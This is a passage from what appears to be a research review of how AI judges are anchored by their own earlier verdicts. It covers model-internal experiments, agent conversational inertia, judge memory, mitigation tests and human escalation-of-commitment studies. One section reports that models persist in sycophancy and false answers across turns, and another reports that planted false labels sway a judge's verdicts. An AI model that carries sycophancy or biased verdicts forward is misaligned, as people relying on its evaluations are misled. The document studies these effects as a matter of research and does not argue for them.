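All the experiments described so far changed the text that a model reads and recorded its answer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can also examine and alter the calculations between the text and the answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this for 22 such models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

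### The effect of one word

Armstrong chose 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each of the four categories. For chess, the questions included whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. In each conversation, Armstrong asked the model two different questions about the same item. There were 3,600 question pairs, counting each order separately.

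Armstrong wrote the answer to the first question into the model's turn instead of letting the model generate it. The answer was "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other. Everything else was identical, so any difference in how the model answered the second question must come from that word.

He calls this difference the coupling and measures it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Suppose a model says "Yes" to "Is chess physically demanding?" with a probability of 60% when its earlier answer was that chess is a sport, and 45% when its earlier answer was that it isn't. The coupling is

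$$\kappa = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = 0.41 - (-0.20) = 0.61$$

Coupling is positive when an earlier "Yes" makes a later "Yes" more likely, and negative when it makes one less likely. In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average, ignoring direction. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, the average change was 71 points.

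These answers are one-word opinions about a single thing, with no rubric and no work to grade, so the effect sizes may not apply to judges. Armstrong also never attributes the first answer to anyone else, so the effect he calls "self-commitment" includes any influence of the earlier answer, whether or not it depends on who wrote it.

### Finding and removing a direction

A language model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A list of two numbers would mark a point on a map. The longer lists mark points in a space that nobody can picture, but distances and directions work the same way there.

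For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list at the word "No" from the list at the word "Yes", which gives the direction in which the model's internal state moves when the answer is "Yes" instead of "No". The more similar the directions of two questions were, the more an earlier "Yes" to one favored a later "Yes" to the other. The rank correlation between similarity and this coupling was 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model. Similar wording explains some of this correlation, but 0.27 to 0.68 remained after he controlled for the similarity of the text and of the model's state before it answered.

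The directions of different questions also have a lot in common, so averaging them gives one shared direction per model. Armstrong tested whether the coupling depends on this direction by removing the differences between tokens along it. In a band of layers, he set every token's position along the shared direction to the average for ordinary text and left its position in all other directions unchanged.

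At most 15% of the coupling remained in any model. Among questions the model answered with similar confidence, at most 17% remained in any group. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of the coupling in the 19 instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

This result is partly expected, because the two conversations differ in one word and the shared direction is defined as the average difference that word makes. But a single average might not have worked for questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians alike. Since it did, these models apparently record an earlier "Yes" in much the same form whatever the question was.

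In some models, the shared direction affects answers even when there is no earlier answer for it to record. Armstrong also removed it while the models answered single questions on their own. Even in a gentler version of the procedure, which left the first token unchanged to protect the model's general language ability, Qwen3-1.7B reversed its answer on 40% of these questions. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models reversed theirs on 10% or fewer. For those 16, the removal seems to have blocked the influence of the earlier answer without disabling the model's ability to say yes or no.

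### The same record with opposite effects

The record of the earlier answer takes a stable form within each model, but its effect on the next answer varies enormously between models.

| Model and instructions | Pairs in which an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, as a survey respondent | 100% |
| Mistral-7B before instruction tuning, as a survey respondent | 93% |
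| Mistral-7B after instruction tuning, as a survey respondent | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as a survey respondent | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as a survey respondent | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as a helpful assistant | 81% |

Some negative couplings make sense, since someone who has just called chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But every model answered the same pairs, so the meaning of the questions can't explain why the share ranges from 12% to 100% across models.

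Armstrong traced much of the variation to the second question. He pushed the model's state a fixed distance along the shared direction and recorded which way the second answer moved. In 19 of the 20 models he tested this way, that movement predicted the pair's coupling fairly well. He could predict little about the coupling from how strongly the first answer had moved the state along that direction.

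In three models compared before and after instruction tuning, the share of questions with a response in the opposite direction rose from 0% to 49% (Mistral-7B), from 0% to 14% (Qwen3-4B) and from 21% to 43% (Qwen2.5-7B). The coupling was also spread across more attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in the larger models. Ten heads accounted for all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters.

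The last two rows of the table describe the same model with different system prompts, and they are the most difficult to reconcile with a general rule. Five other models that Armstrong tested with both prompts changed much less, by under 18 percentage points. Still, if judges behave like this, a developer who measures assimilation with one model and prompt can't assume that the next version will show it too. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar problem with security labels, where softer wording nearly removed GPT-5.2's tendency to go against the label.

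### Three explanations and what they predict

Armstrong's measurements show where in the model an earlier answer influences a later one, but not why it does. One possible explanation is *pattern continuation*. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and after nine rejections in a row, a tenth is a good guess.

Another explanation is that the judge *infers the standard* from past decisions. A phrase like "production-ready" is vague, and those decisions are evidence of how strictly this team applies it, so on this account it is reasonable for the judge to rely on them.

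The remaining possible explanation, and the only one that involves commitment, is *self-consistency*, a learned tendency to stand by one's own earlier statements. Models could learn this from text written by people, who usually defend what they have said.

| Explanation | Author of the earlier verdicts | Number of earlier verdicts | Difficulty of the new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern continuation | Naming a different author changes nothing, but the format and position of the verdicts may matter | The pull grows as the pattern gets longer | Largest effect on borderline items |
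| Inferring the standard | A reliable author counts for more, and the judge's own verdicts get no special weight | The effect grows quickly, then levels off | Large effect on borderline items, none where the rules settle the answer |
| Self-consistency | The judge's own verdicts count for more | One verdict on the same item is enough | Largest effect where the judge could defend either verdict |

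The last column does little to distinguish the explanations, because any constant shift in log-odds changes borderline verdicts most, whatever causes it. A coupling of 0.61 can move an answer by 15 points, from 42.5% to 57.5%, but it moves an answer at 98% by less than one point. Temkit and Yao et al. both found larger effects on borderline items, and all three explanations can account for that.

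### Longer histories

Evidence for pattern continuation comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding a way through a maze. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined which earlier tokens a model attends to as it writes. They found that when the model writes the tenth token of a new reply, for example, it attends heavily to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on earlier replies increased, while the share on the user's messages stayed about the same.

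The agents also did worse with more history. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points across eight tasks with the whole conversation in its context and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, at 64.6 against 66.0. Wan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose with a short history. This reduced the position-matched attention by about 11% and raised the scores, which suggests but doesn't prove that the copying was lowering them.

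Judges may be especially prone to such copying because they usually reply in a fixed format. If every reply begins with the decision, a judge that attends to the matching position in earlier replies will attend to its earlier decisions. Nobody appears to have measured this in a judge.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether refusals, false answers and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) tend to repeat within a conversation. In one set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after complying.

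The researchers had arranged the requests so that neighbors were similar, so even a model that judged each request separately would refuse in streaks. To check for this, they compared cases in which Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question after different earlier behavior. Their measure adds the probability of repeating a behavior to the probability of repeating its absence, so a model unaffected by its history scores 1. The main experiment gave about 1.6 for refusals, whereas the check gave 1.17 on one set of requests and 1.05 on the other. Similar questions therefore probably caused much of what looked like a very strong habit, and they may also be why most of the persistence disappeared when the team shuffled the topics.

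Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between a model's average internal state when it showed a behavior and its average state when it didn't. Behaviors with wider angles persisted more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across models and datasets. Refusals account for most of this pattern, since they had both the widest angles and the most persistence. Simhi and colleagues observed the internal states without altering them, so their evidence that the internal difference causes the persistence is weaker than Armstrong's. They also found that the latest turn had the most influence and that turns two or three steps back had less.

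Judges themselves show less sign of a growing pull. Temkit argues that the lack of growth between five and fifty earlier judgments rules out gradual Bayesian updating, in which each new piece of evidence shifts the judge's belief a little further. But updating can be nearly complete after five cases. Suppose a judge begins by thinking it equally likely that a team rejects 80% of submissions or 40%. After five rejections in a row, the probability that the team is the stricter kind is

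$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.97$$

and another 45 rejections can add only three points. A flat curve between five and fifty is what we'd expect from a judge that infers the standard. It fits less well with a pattern that should get stronger with every repetition. Temkit's results have a bigger problem for pattern continuation, though, since by the paper's own formula approvals became *more* common after a run of rejections.

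### Whose verdict it was

Self-consistency is the only explanation that gives a judge's own verdict extra weight, so experiments on authorship should be the best test of it. The strongest support is still from Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model stopped favoring a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, so the result could also reflect a sensible use of evidence.

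In Wang and Koch's moral dilemmas, models were most likely to adopt a planted position when it was presented as their own, less likely when it was attributed to the user, and least likely when it was attributed to another AI. The difference was large in older models and much smaller in newer ones. Once a model had adopted the position, its supposed source no longer affected whether the model kept it. GPT-4o persisted in about 24% of cases, whatever the source.

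*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no sign that models favored drafts they had actually written. Four models wrote drafts and then, in the same conversation, considered corrections known to be good. They rejected 15.3% of the corrections, while models that saw the same drafts in a new conversation rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections in the original conversation to 2.7 points more. The experiment tested drafts rather than verdicts, and a model can check whether a draft follows its instructions. The result fits the previous section's suggestion that authorship matters more for bare opinions than for work the model can inspect.

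An earlier verdict's position in the conversation is a poor test of self-consistency. Wan and colleagues' agents drew on the matching positions in their own earlier replies. This could make a model repeat its own verdicts more than other people's, even if it doesn't favor them for being its own. It could also contribute to the bias that Khullar and colleagues found when they moved a patch into the model's own turn. Yao and colleagues found no difference between types of turn, but they supplied all three past cases in one block, so the context contained no series of earlier replies to imitate.

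Armstrong's method could separate these possibilities. A researcher could keep the first answer in the same place, change only the sentence that names its author, and see whether the coupling changes. If it did, the researcher could then test whether the author's name alters the model's record of the answer or how the model uses that record when it processes the later question.

### What past cases should teach a judge

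If a judge infers the standard from past decisions, some decisions should be more informative than others. For example, a refund desk's denial of a strong request is good evidence that the desk is strict, but its denial of a hopeless request is very little evidence of that.

The refund experiment by Yao and colleagues partly fits this. DeepSeek approved least often next to strong cases with recorded denials and most often next to weak cases with recorded approvals, the two most informative combinations.

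The uninformative combinations are harder to explain. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the borderline requests when it saw no past cases, but only 28.7% when it saw them next to weak cases with correct denials. In the Steam example, a denial for someone who had played for 120 hours should hardly affect the verdict on a customer who had played for three. Pattern continuation predicts this drop, since the context contains three denials in a row. But it also predicts that approval would rise after three correct approvals of strong cases, when in fact it fell to 44.1%.

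The simplest form of pattern continuation, repeating the last few decisions, also can't explain why recorded decisions had about five times as much effect when they came from near-copies of the request being judged as when they came from near-copies of another request. A judge that infers the standard would give closer cases more weight, but so would a model that copies more selectively, by searching the context for similar text and repeating whatever came after it.

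*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) gives some evidence that copying is often unselective in another way. It used GPT-4o to rate how closely models' final answers in multi-turn tasks followed their preceding replies. The answers followed good and bad earlier reasoning about equally closely. A model that treated its earlier reasoning as evidence should have relied more on the good reasoning, unless it couldn't tell the two apart.

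None of the three explanations predicts the facts effect, in which strong past cases lower approval even when the context shows no decisions. Without earlier decisions, the judge has no run of verdicts to continue, no ruling from which to infer a standard and no earlier statement to defend. The effect requires a separate explanation based on comparing the cases themselves. An account that covers only the influence of earlier verdicts will get the net effect wrong whenever the quality of the earlier work also matters.

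## Judges that keep a memory, and tests of remedies

Some developers deliberately give a judge its earlier verdicts, hoping it will judge better by building on them. A few have tested this by switching the memory off.

### Memory in working judges

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a judge that inspects the files a coding agent has produced and decides whether they satisfy each requirement of the task. One task is to write a program that recognizes emotion in speech, and its requirements include loading a particular dataset and saving the program's accuracy to a file. The 55 tasks have 365 requirements in all.

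The team added the judge's modules one at a time and, after each addition, measured how often its verdicts on the work of OpenHands, a coding agent, matched the consensus of three human experts. Letting the judge read files raised agreement from 75.95% to 82.24%, and helping it locate the right file raised it to 90.44%. A memory of earlier judgments, added near the end, lowered agreement from 88.52% to 87.97%.

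Zhuge and colleagues call the memory detrimental. They suspect that marking one requirement as satisfied made the judge too ready to mark the next one satisfied. But the change amounts to two verdicts out of 365, and a second run of the same judge could easily differ by that much.

The loss may have been larger. The team dropped modules that made the judge clearly worse, but the paper doesn't state whether they had dropped the planning module, which had just lowered agreement from 90.16% to 88.52%. If they had, adding memory led to a net loss of eight correct verdicts. Whether chance could explain that loss depends on how many verdicts changed. If only eight changed, all for the worse, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.008). If 20 changed, 14 for the worse and six for the better, the net loss would be the same, but chance would be a plausible explanation (p ≈ 0.12).

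To test the suspicion, the team would need to count how many requirements the judge wrongly marked as satisfied with and without memory, but the paper reports only overall agreement for this comparison. Some influence between requirements is also legitimate, since a finding that the program never ran is a good reason to doubt a chart of its accuracy.

In their survey, You and colleagues call this system "a cautionary rather than an anchor example" of memory, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two verdicts. More usefully, they show that judges differ in what they store, and that many keep evidence rather than verdicts. For example, the fact-checking judge TALE keeps its search queries, summaries of what it found and its notes on them. They also warn that memory can carry a mistake from one case to the next, keep outdated judgments in use and apply one user's standards to another's work,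 but they don't measure any of these risks.

Memory did help in a group of models that predicts the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases from the facts, described in *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026). One model drafts a judgment without access to the memory. Another, the supervisor, compares the draft with the statutes, similar past cases and short rules drawn from those cases, then approves it or sends it back.

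In one case, a man at a public barbecue stall hit a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger had looked at him. The drafting model chose the article on intentional injury. The supervisor rejected the draft because of a stored rule that venting anger in a public place falls under the article on provoking trouble.

On recent cases, the system chose the right article 86.55% of the time without its memory and 90.56% with it. Accuracy on the charge rose from 81.30% to 85.84%, and accuracy on the prison term rose by one point. On an older dataset, all three measures improved by about 3 to 4 points. Removing only the distilled rules cut the gain in article accuracy on the recent cases by about half.

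Liao and colleagues' system archives a case only if its prediction matched the true outcome, so the archive contains no known mistakes. Their result therefore doesn't show what happens when a judge rereads its own unchecked verdicts. A judge that handles refunds or reviews code seldom has true outcomes to check its verdicts against. The archive also stores the reasoning behind each outcome, which a new judge can compare with the case at hand.

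There is little evidence from judges in everyday use. Atlassian compared live code reviews with and without a similar past task, but the two groups were not strictly comparable. Kapetanovic and colleagues used compliance messages from a working system but judged them again offline. Neither study followed a judge for months as its own verdicts accumulated in its record.

### What a fresh context costs

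A judge that starts each verdict in a fresh context cannot be influenced by its earlier ones, and Temkit recommends this as the default. What the judge loses without that memory is still an open question.

Judging in a fresh context can lose information. The legal system did worse without its archive, and DeepSeek may have done worse on Yao and colleagues' arithmetic cases without correctly decided examples beside them. When an author resubmits work, the last review lists the faults the author was supposed to fix. A judge that doesn't see that review has to find them again and may miss some. One compromise is to pass on the comments without the score, but the comments can reveal roughly what the score was.

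Judging each request in a fresh context can also make verdicts less consistent. Suppose two customers send a refund desk the same borderline request, and the judge approves such a request 55% of the time in a fresh context. The chance that the customers get different answers is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 50%. Taking the majority of five calls for each customer only lowers this to 48%. For a request that the judge approves 80% of the time, the same vote lowers the chance from 32% to 11%. Voting therefore helps least with borderline requests, where different answers are most likely.

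Showing the judge its record doesn't guarantee consistency either. In Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, accurate records of near-identical cases changed DeepSeek's approval rate by only about 15 percentage points. A more direct solution is to settle the borderline question once, write the answer into the criteria, and give every fresh context the same rule. The distilled rules in the legal system work somewhat like this, though its models also saw past cases.

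Whether judging each item in a fresh call costs more depends on how the developer would otherwise build the batch. For 25 items of 300 tokens each and criteria of 1,000 tokens, one prompt containing everything uses 8,500 input tokens, and 25 fresh calls use 32,500. A conversation that handles one item per turn uses 122,500, not counting the replies, because every turn resends the earlier turns. Discounts for repeated text can shrink these gaps considerably.

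### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

If the history has to stay in the prompt, a developer can tell the judge to disregard it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, first on one summary and then on the compliance messages. They warned the judge to use only the rubric and to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They also tried a step-by-step prompt in which the judge had to analyze each criterion separately before giving a score.

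The table shows the average scores for the summary. The last two columns are straight-line estimates based on the slopes in the paper.

| Prompt | No prior score | Failing prior score (average) | After a prior score of 1.0 | After a prior score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 3.08 | 4.55 |

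Neither remedy reduced the average drop, which was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis.

With the warning, however, any failing prior score lowered the summary's score by almost half a point, whatever its value. The warning therefore helped after a prior score of 1.0, where the ordinary prompt led to a drop of about 0.8 points, but made the effect worse after a prior score of 3.9, where the ordinary prompt led to almost no drop.

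The warning also raised the score when the prompt contained no history to ignore. A developer who looked only at resubmitted work would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04, just over the pass mark, and might wrongly conclude that the prior score no longer affected the judge's scores.

Results were better on the compliance messages. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 labeled correctly in each of two groups. The first group contains messages that the old classifier had mislabeled. The second contains messages that it had labeled correctly, but for which the team planted a false label.

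| Prompt | 222 real errors, label hidden | 222 real errors, label shown | 219 planted errors, label hidden | 219 planted errors, label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |
| Step by step | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 got 163 of the planted cases right whether or not it saw the false label. With the ordinary prompt and the label hidden, it got 167 right, so the recovery was not quite full. The 95% interval for the effect of seeing the label with the warning in place runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. Seven correct verdicts still switched to the false label, but gains on other messages offset them.

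Across both groups combined, wrong labels lowered the ordinary prompt's total from 215 to 175. The warning raised it to 213 with the labels visible. With the labels hidden, the total was 229 with the same warning and 231 with the step-by-step prompt. So on these messages, changing the prompt was no substitute for removing the wrong labels.

The warning may stop the judge from moving toward the score or label it sees, but not from marking down work resubmitted after failing. That would fit the results on both tasks. The scoring task could involve both effects. On the compliance messages, a revision note alone made no difference, so the warning only had to stop the judge from moving toward the label. This explanation is a guess based on one model and two tasks.

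Reasoning had mixed results in other experiments too. It reduced the label effect in the refund experiment but did not consistently make Claude Sonnet 4 a fairer judge of its own patches.

### Re-deciding stored cases

A company that wants its judge to see past cases can check the recorded decisions first. Yao and colleagues tested this with a store of 468 past cases under invented policies, in which they reversed some of the recorded decisions. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search found the three most similar cases. A verifier model, either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5, decided those cases again from their facts alone. DeepSeek then judged the new request, seeing the verifier's decisions instead of the recorded ones.

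In the full version, the verifier made a separate call for each of the three past cases. In a cheaper version, it decided all three in one call, then made separate calls only for cases that it was unsure about or that matched the request especially well.

The team had set a goal in advance that the remedy should cut the shift caused by reversing a random quarter of the recorded decisions by at least 70%. The four combinations of verifier and version cut it by 31% to 50%, and none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero.

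That measure also counts shifts caused by the verifier's own mistakes. The team also measured only how far DeepSeek's decisions moved in the direction of the reversed records, compared with its decisions when every record was correct. The table gives the results, in percentage points, when a quarter of the records were reversed.

| Decisions shown with the past cases | Errors at random | Errors in the cases the search ranks highest |
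|---|---|---|
| As stored | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Re-decided by a verifier | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| None | 2.9 | 16.7 |

By this measure, re-deciding the cases removed most of the damage. But the team had not originally planned this analysis, and it does not cover how a verifier affects a record that was already correct. With no errors in the store, adding a verifier changed 22% to 30% of DeepSeek's decisions, while repeating the calls changed 15%. For three of the four combinations, the difference could be due to chance. The test also favored DeepSeek as a verifier, since the team had kept many of the stored cases because DeepSeek decided them as intended.

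Leaving out the recorded decisions takes no extra effort and worked about as well when the errors were random. It looks worse in the other column, but that may be partly because of the baseline used. In the main refund experiment, removing the correct denials from weak past cases raised DeepSeek's approval rate from 28.7% to 59.2%. That is a 30-point error relative to the correct record, but only a 4-point error relative to a context with no past cases, where DeepSeek approved 55.1%.

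A developer has to decide whether the judge's verdicts should match its baseline or the verdicts it would give with an accurate record. Re-deciding stored cases is meant to produce the latter, but even an accurate record shifts verdicts away from the baseline. Leaving the decisions out of the record doesn't generally restore the baseline either, because the facts of strong past cases lower approval on their own.

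When DeepSeek acted as the verifier, it served as a blinded copy of the judge for the past cases. A judge could also consult a blinded copy about the current item, using a tool that sends the item and the criteria, without the history, to a fresh call of the same model and returns the verdict. Yao and colleagues did not test this. The judge would then have both the old verdict and the new one in its context, and it might still follow the old one. If a program made it adopt the new verdict, the result would be the same as using a fresh context. The arrangement makes sense only if the judge needs the history for something else, such as checking whether the author fixed the faults noted in the last review.

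### Changing the order of a batch

Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items in a batch when fresh contexts cost too much. The evidence is a trial in which GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B each judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation, with their own answers in view. The sorted order put seven clearly good items first, then seven ambiguous ones, then seven clearly bad ones. The balanced order alternated between items that deserved a "yes" and those that deserved a "no".

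In the sorted order, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. Temkit interprets this as drift, in which each rejection makes the next more likely. But a judge without memory should also approve the good items at the start and reject the bad ones at the end. If positions are numbered from zero, as in the paper's other experiment on position, the bad items begin at position 14.

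The size of the trend doesn't indicate drift either. The rank correlation between position and the share of "no" answers was 0.86. A judge with no memory would produce a correlation of 0.94 if it approved every good item, rejected every bad one and was evenly split on each ambiguous one. The correlation would be 0.82 if it gave all the ambiguous items the same verdict. The balanced order showed no significant trend, as we would also expect from a judge with no memory.

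To detect drift, we need to compare each item with its own baseline in a fresh context. In that comparison, the sorted order had no significant effect (average bias score −0.015), while the balanced order had a clear one (−0.116). This doesn't prove that sorting is safe, because the average for the sorted order could hide shifts in opposite directions, but the trial gives no reason to prefer balancing. A better trial would also run the sorted batch in reverse, so that the same ambiguous items followed good items in one run and bad items in the other.

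Temkit also suggests using fresh contexts only for items on which the judge is uncertain, and identifying them by the probability of the judge's first word. This saves little if the probability comes from a fresh call, because that call already provides the verdict. If the probability comes from the batch, the earlier verdicts may have changed it.

Lowering the temperature did not reduce the bias in Temkit's test of GPT-4.1 Nano. When code-review items followed histories of mostly "no" answers, the average bias score was −0.28 at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 and −0.11 at 1.0, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chen, Fang and colleagues tried persona prompts against threshold priming, but the effect varied so widely between models that the prompts are hard to recommend.

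### A paired test for a judge

Since these remedies depend so much on the model and the task, a team that runs a judge should test it on its own items. Each item should appear both with and without earlier verdicts:

1. Collect past items that people have labeled without seeing any of the judge's verdicts. Otherwise the labels may contain the same anchoring.
2. Run each item ten times in a fresh context. Keep the borderline items and some clear ones of both kinds. Then collect new fresh runs for the baseline, because some items will have split evenly the first time by luck.
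3. Run the same items with a low prior score and with a high one, assigned without regard to quality and in the pipeline's usual wording. Add a version with the same block of text but no score.
4. Run them again with the real earlier verdicts.
5. Average the runs for each item first, then calculate the uncertainty across items.

For a judge that works in batches, the low and high conditions should contain the same earlier items with the recorded decisions switched. Otherwise the test will mix the effect of the decisions with the effect of the items.

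Using both a low and a high score separates two effects. Let F be the average in a fresh context, L the average after a low prior score and H the average after a high one. Then

$$\text{pull toward the value} = H - L, \qquad \text{common shift} = \frac{H + L}{2} - F$$

Suppose the upload feature averages 3.9 in a fresh context, 3.2 after a prior score of 2.0 and 4.0 after a prior score of 4.8. The pull toward the prior score is the difference between the last two averages, 0.8 points. The common shift is −0.3, because the midpoint of those two averages is 3.6, which is 0.3 below the fresh average. A test with only the low score would show a drop of 0.7, but not that part of the drop occurs with any prior score. The version with no score helps to show whether the common shift comes from the score or from the rest of the block.

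The human labels show whether a shift does any harm. Here are made-up results for 100 borderline items, of which people approved 50 and rejected 50.

| What the judge sees | Approvals among the 50 good items | Approvals among the 50 bad items | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier verdict | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Arbitrary low score | 22 | 12 | 60 |
| Arbitrary high score | 38 | 28 | 60 |
| Real earlier verdict | 37 | 15 | 72 |

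Accuracy is the same in the first three rows, although the number of approvals ranges from 34 to 66. A team that measured only accuracy would therefore miss the effect of the arbitrary scores. Counting good and bad items separately shows that the judge approves eight more bad items when the score is high.

Whether the judge should see the real history, which looks like the better choice in the last row, depends on the judge's job. Suppose the earlier verdicts were right on 75 of the 100 items. Without them, the judge overturns 12 of the 25 mistakes and 27 correct verdicts. With them in view, it overturns only five mistakes and eight correct verdicts. If the company acts on the new verdict alone, the history improves its decisions, though keeping the old verdicts would have been better still. If the judge is there to catch the earlier reviewer's mistakes, the history makes it miss seven more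 of them but raise 19 fewer false alarms.

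## Studies of people who judge what they once approved

The suspicion that a language-model judge will stand by a verdict because the verdict was its own comes from research on people. Psychologists call this tendency escalation of commitment. When a course of action goes badly, people who chose it put more into it than people who didn't. Most of this research concerns investments, but some of it concerns supervisors who appraise employees they once hired or promoted, which is closer to the position of a judge that can see its own earlier approval.

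### Own choices and inherited ones

Later studies followed the model of *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played a company executive. Some chose which of the company's two divisions should get extra research money, and the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw the chosen division's results for the next five years, good or bad, and decided how much more money it should get. Students gave a failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves than when a predecessor had.

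No one knows the right amount of money to give a struggling division, so researchers measure escalation as the difference between what these two groups give. The people who inherited the decision serve as the baseline, as a model with a fresh context would. The comparison is less exact than with a model, though, because the two groups contain different people, who may have preferred different divisions from the start.

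*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments with a German version of Staw's case. The table shows the average amount participants put into a division that had been losing money.

| Experiment | Participants | Money available | Own choice | Inherited choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | €8m | €3.74m | €3.60m |
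| 2 | 204 | €20m | €10.00m | €8.56m |
| 3 | 164 | €20m | €11.48m | €8.66m |
| 4 | 204 | €20m | €10.05m | €7.74m |

In the last three experiments, people who had chosen the division invested €1.4 million to €2.8 million more in it than people who had inherited it. The paper's statistics imply effect sizes of roughly d = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. At d = 0.5, a random person who had chosen the division would invest more than a random person who had inherited it about 64% of the time. If responsibility made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

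The first experiment found almost no gap. Its participants had asked for extra information before deciding, but the experimenters told them to decide without it. Schultze and colleagues suspect that this artificial step removed the effect.

Other teams have had mixed success in repeating Staw's result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation; participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one failed attempt (Białek and colleagues') and one mixed one. Since Schultze and colleagues found a gap in three fairly large experiments, the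 effect seems more likely to depend on details of the set-up than not to exist, but it will often be absent.

### Whether bad news sets it off

In theory, people escalate after bad results because they have something to justify. Testing this requires a comparison with people who received good results. Staw's experiment and the first of the four by Schultze and colleagues included such people.

In one part of Schultze and colleagues' first experiment, all the participants had chosen the division themselves and were offered no extra information. They invested €4.72 million in it after losses and €3.68 million after good results. The theory predicts this difference, but participants might also have invested more after losses because they thought a struggling division needed the money more.

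The other part included people who had inherited the choice. People who had chosen the division put in €3.74 million after losses and €3.11 million after good results, while those who had inherited it put in €3.60 million and €4.08 million. So bad news pushed the two groups in opposite directions, and the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.04). However, after losses the groups were only €0.14 million apart. Most of the interaction comes from people giving less to a *successful* division that they had chosen, which isn't what self-justification is supposed to explain. (The paper's text describes that group as investing slightly more than the others, but its table of averages shows that it invested the least.)

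### Reading the same reports differently

The common claim that people look for information to defend their bad choices rests mostly on one experiment by Conlon and Parks (1987), according to Schultze and colleagues. The experiment had only 12 people in each condition. People responsible for a failure tended to ask for information about the project's past rather than its prospects. But the item they asked for most often was supposed to explain past successes and failures, which anyone would want to understand before deciding whether to continue. When Schultze and colleagues asked other people to rate how useful each item would be for making a good decision, that one scored highest.

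In the researchers' own second experiment, participants could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half of which recommended further investment. They read 5.8 reports on average and chose almost equal numbers from each side, whether or not they had chosen the division themselves. The third experiment, in which participants chose four reports out of eight, had a similar result.

The difference appeared when people evaluated what they had read. In the third experiment, participants scored each report from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. Schultze and colleagues compared these scores with those of outsiders who had no investment decision to make. Participants who had inherited the choice agreed with the outsiders on average, but those who had made it leaned toward further investment by 0.40 points per report, scoring supportive reports higher, critical ones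 lower, or both.

In the fourth experiment, everyone read four reports, two on each side. The gap between the groups was similar, at 0.48 points. But the people who had made the choice were close to the outsiders, while those who had inherited it leaned toward withdrawal, so it is harder to say which group was biased. Schultze and colleagues point out that the outsiders had rated the critical reports slightly higher to begin with, and that adjusting for this would bring the result into line with the third experiment.

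The fourth experiment helps estimate how much a lean of 0.48 points on the eleven-point scale could affect investment. Some participants received well-argued reports in favor of investing and others received weak ones. The better reports were rated about 2.1 points higher, which is about one point when averaged over all four reports, and they raised investment by €2.26 million. At that rate, a lean of 0.48 points would change investment by about €1 million. The same calculation with strong and weak critical reports gives about €0.7 million. The biased reading could therefore account for roughly 30% to 45% of the €2.3 million gap between the groups. The paper's own mediation analysis gives a similar share, a little over a third.

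This kind of bias is hard to detect from outside because a log of what the reviewer read would not show it. A reviewer reconsidering an approval may read the objections as carefully as the supporting evidence and still find the objections a little less convincing.

### People they had hired or promoted

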